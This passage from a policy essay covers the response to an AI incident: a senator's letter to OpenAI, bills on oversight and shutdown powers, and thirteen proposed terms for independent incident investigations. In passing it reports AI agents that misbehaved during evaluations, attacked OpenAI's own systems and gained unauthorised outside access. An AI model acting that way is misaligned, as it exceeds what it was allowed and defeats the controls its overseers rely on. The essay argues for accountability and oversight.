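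Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and asked for answers by 1 October, according to MeriTalk (2026). He requested a full timeline, the identity of every model involved, source code, logs and internal communications. He also asked why the outside investigators had limited access, and requested the agreements that governed their work.

The letter covers much of what the METR agreement left out, including the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hawley claims that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. METR's investigation can't confirm or refute this because METR did not examine when OpenAI learned of the misbehaviour.

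A letter can't compel a company to answer, but Senate committees can issue subpoenas. Congressional inquiries can question senior managers and make documents public. They are less suited to patient technical work, and politicians may prefer a dramatic answer to an uncertain one. Arnold and Llerena report that several state attorneys general have also shown interest in the incident. If they all ask for evidence, OpenAI should give each a copy from the same sealed set, so that differences between their findings don't come from different data.

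Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to the Indian Express. A shutdown power should come with a duty to preserve evidence. Otherwise, an official could order a shutdown that clears the memory investigators need, even when isolating the model would have been just as safe.

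Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company before anything goes wrong, could reduce the delay before outsiders start work. They would already know the systems and have accounts, so they could watch the first copies of the evidence being made. But they may become friendly with the staff or take part in decisions. An evaluator who had agreed on 27 June that the ExploitGym run could continue would be an interested witness, so someone else would have to lead the inquiry.

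### Minimum terms to sign in advance

A developer can sign an agreement with outside investigators without waiting for a new law, and do so while neither side knows what the next incident will reveal. The numbers below are starting points, and a small company may need a smaller version of the agreement.

1. **Trigger.** The agreement takes effect if a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, contributes to serious harm or defeats the controls meant to contain it. The developer tells the investigators within 24 hours.
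2. **Choice of investigators.** The developer approves at least three groups in advance, and an outside body chooses one that has no stake in the incident. The developer can't replace it because of its findings.
3. **Scope.** The inquiry runs from the first related warning until the developer has contained the system. For the Hugging Face case, that would mean from May until at least late July. The investigators can extend it if they give written reasons.
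4. **Preservation.** The developer suspends deletion at once and gives the investigators a list of the preserved evidence, with hashes, within two days. It also lists what it has lost.
5. **Data.** The investigators see the full list of data sources and choose the search rules. They can watch staff run each search and test whether the results are complete.
6. **Models.** They can run every model involved on isolated machines, under supervision. If the developer considers this too dangerous, it explains why in writing and an outside expert reviews the decision.
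7. **Staff.** They can interview the people they choose without managers present. Staff can also contact them confidentially.
8. **Time.** A serious case gets at least four investigators for 30 working days, or 120 person-days. METR and Redwood had three people for six days, or 18 person-days. The investigators can return to check their evidence until they publish.
9. **Money.** The developer pays into an independent fund before any incident, and the fund pays the investigators. They disclose free computing credits and any other work for the company.
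10. **Publication.** The investigators decide what to publish. The developer has 10 working days to correct facts and request redactions, but only for personal data, unrepaired security flaws and specific trade secrets. An independent reviewer settles disagreements.
11. **Record of changes.** The published report marks every redaction and gives the reason. A regulator or another agreed outsider keeps the unredacted version and all drafts, along with the developer's comments.
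12. **Legal advice.** The developer's lawyers can advise it separately, but they don't direct the investigation or edit the technical report. The developer agrees not to claim privilege over that report.
13. **Future access.** The developer can't end other research access because of criticism in the report. If it breaks the agreement, the investigators can say so publicly.

The two sides should test these terms once a year with a mock incident. If the investigators can't open a transcript or run a model on the first day of the exercise, the developer can fix the problem before a real incident.
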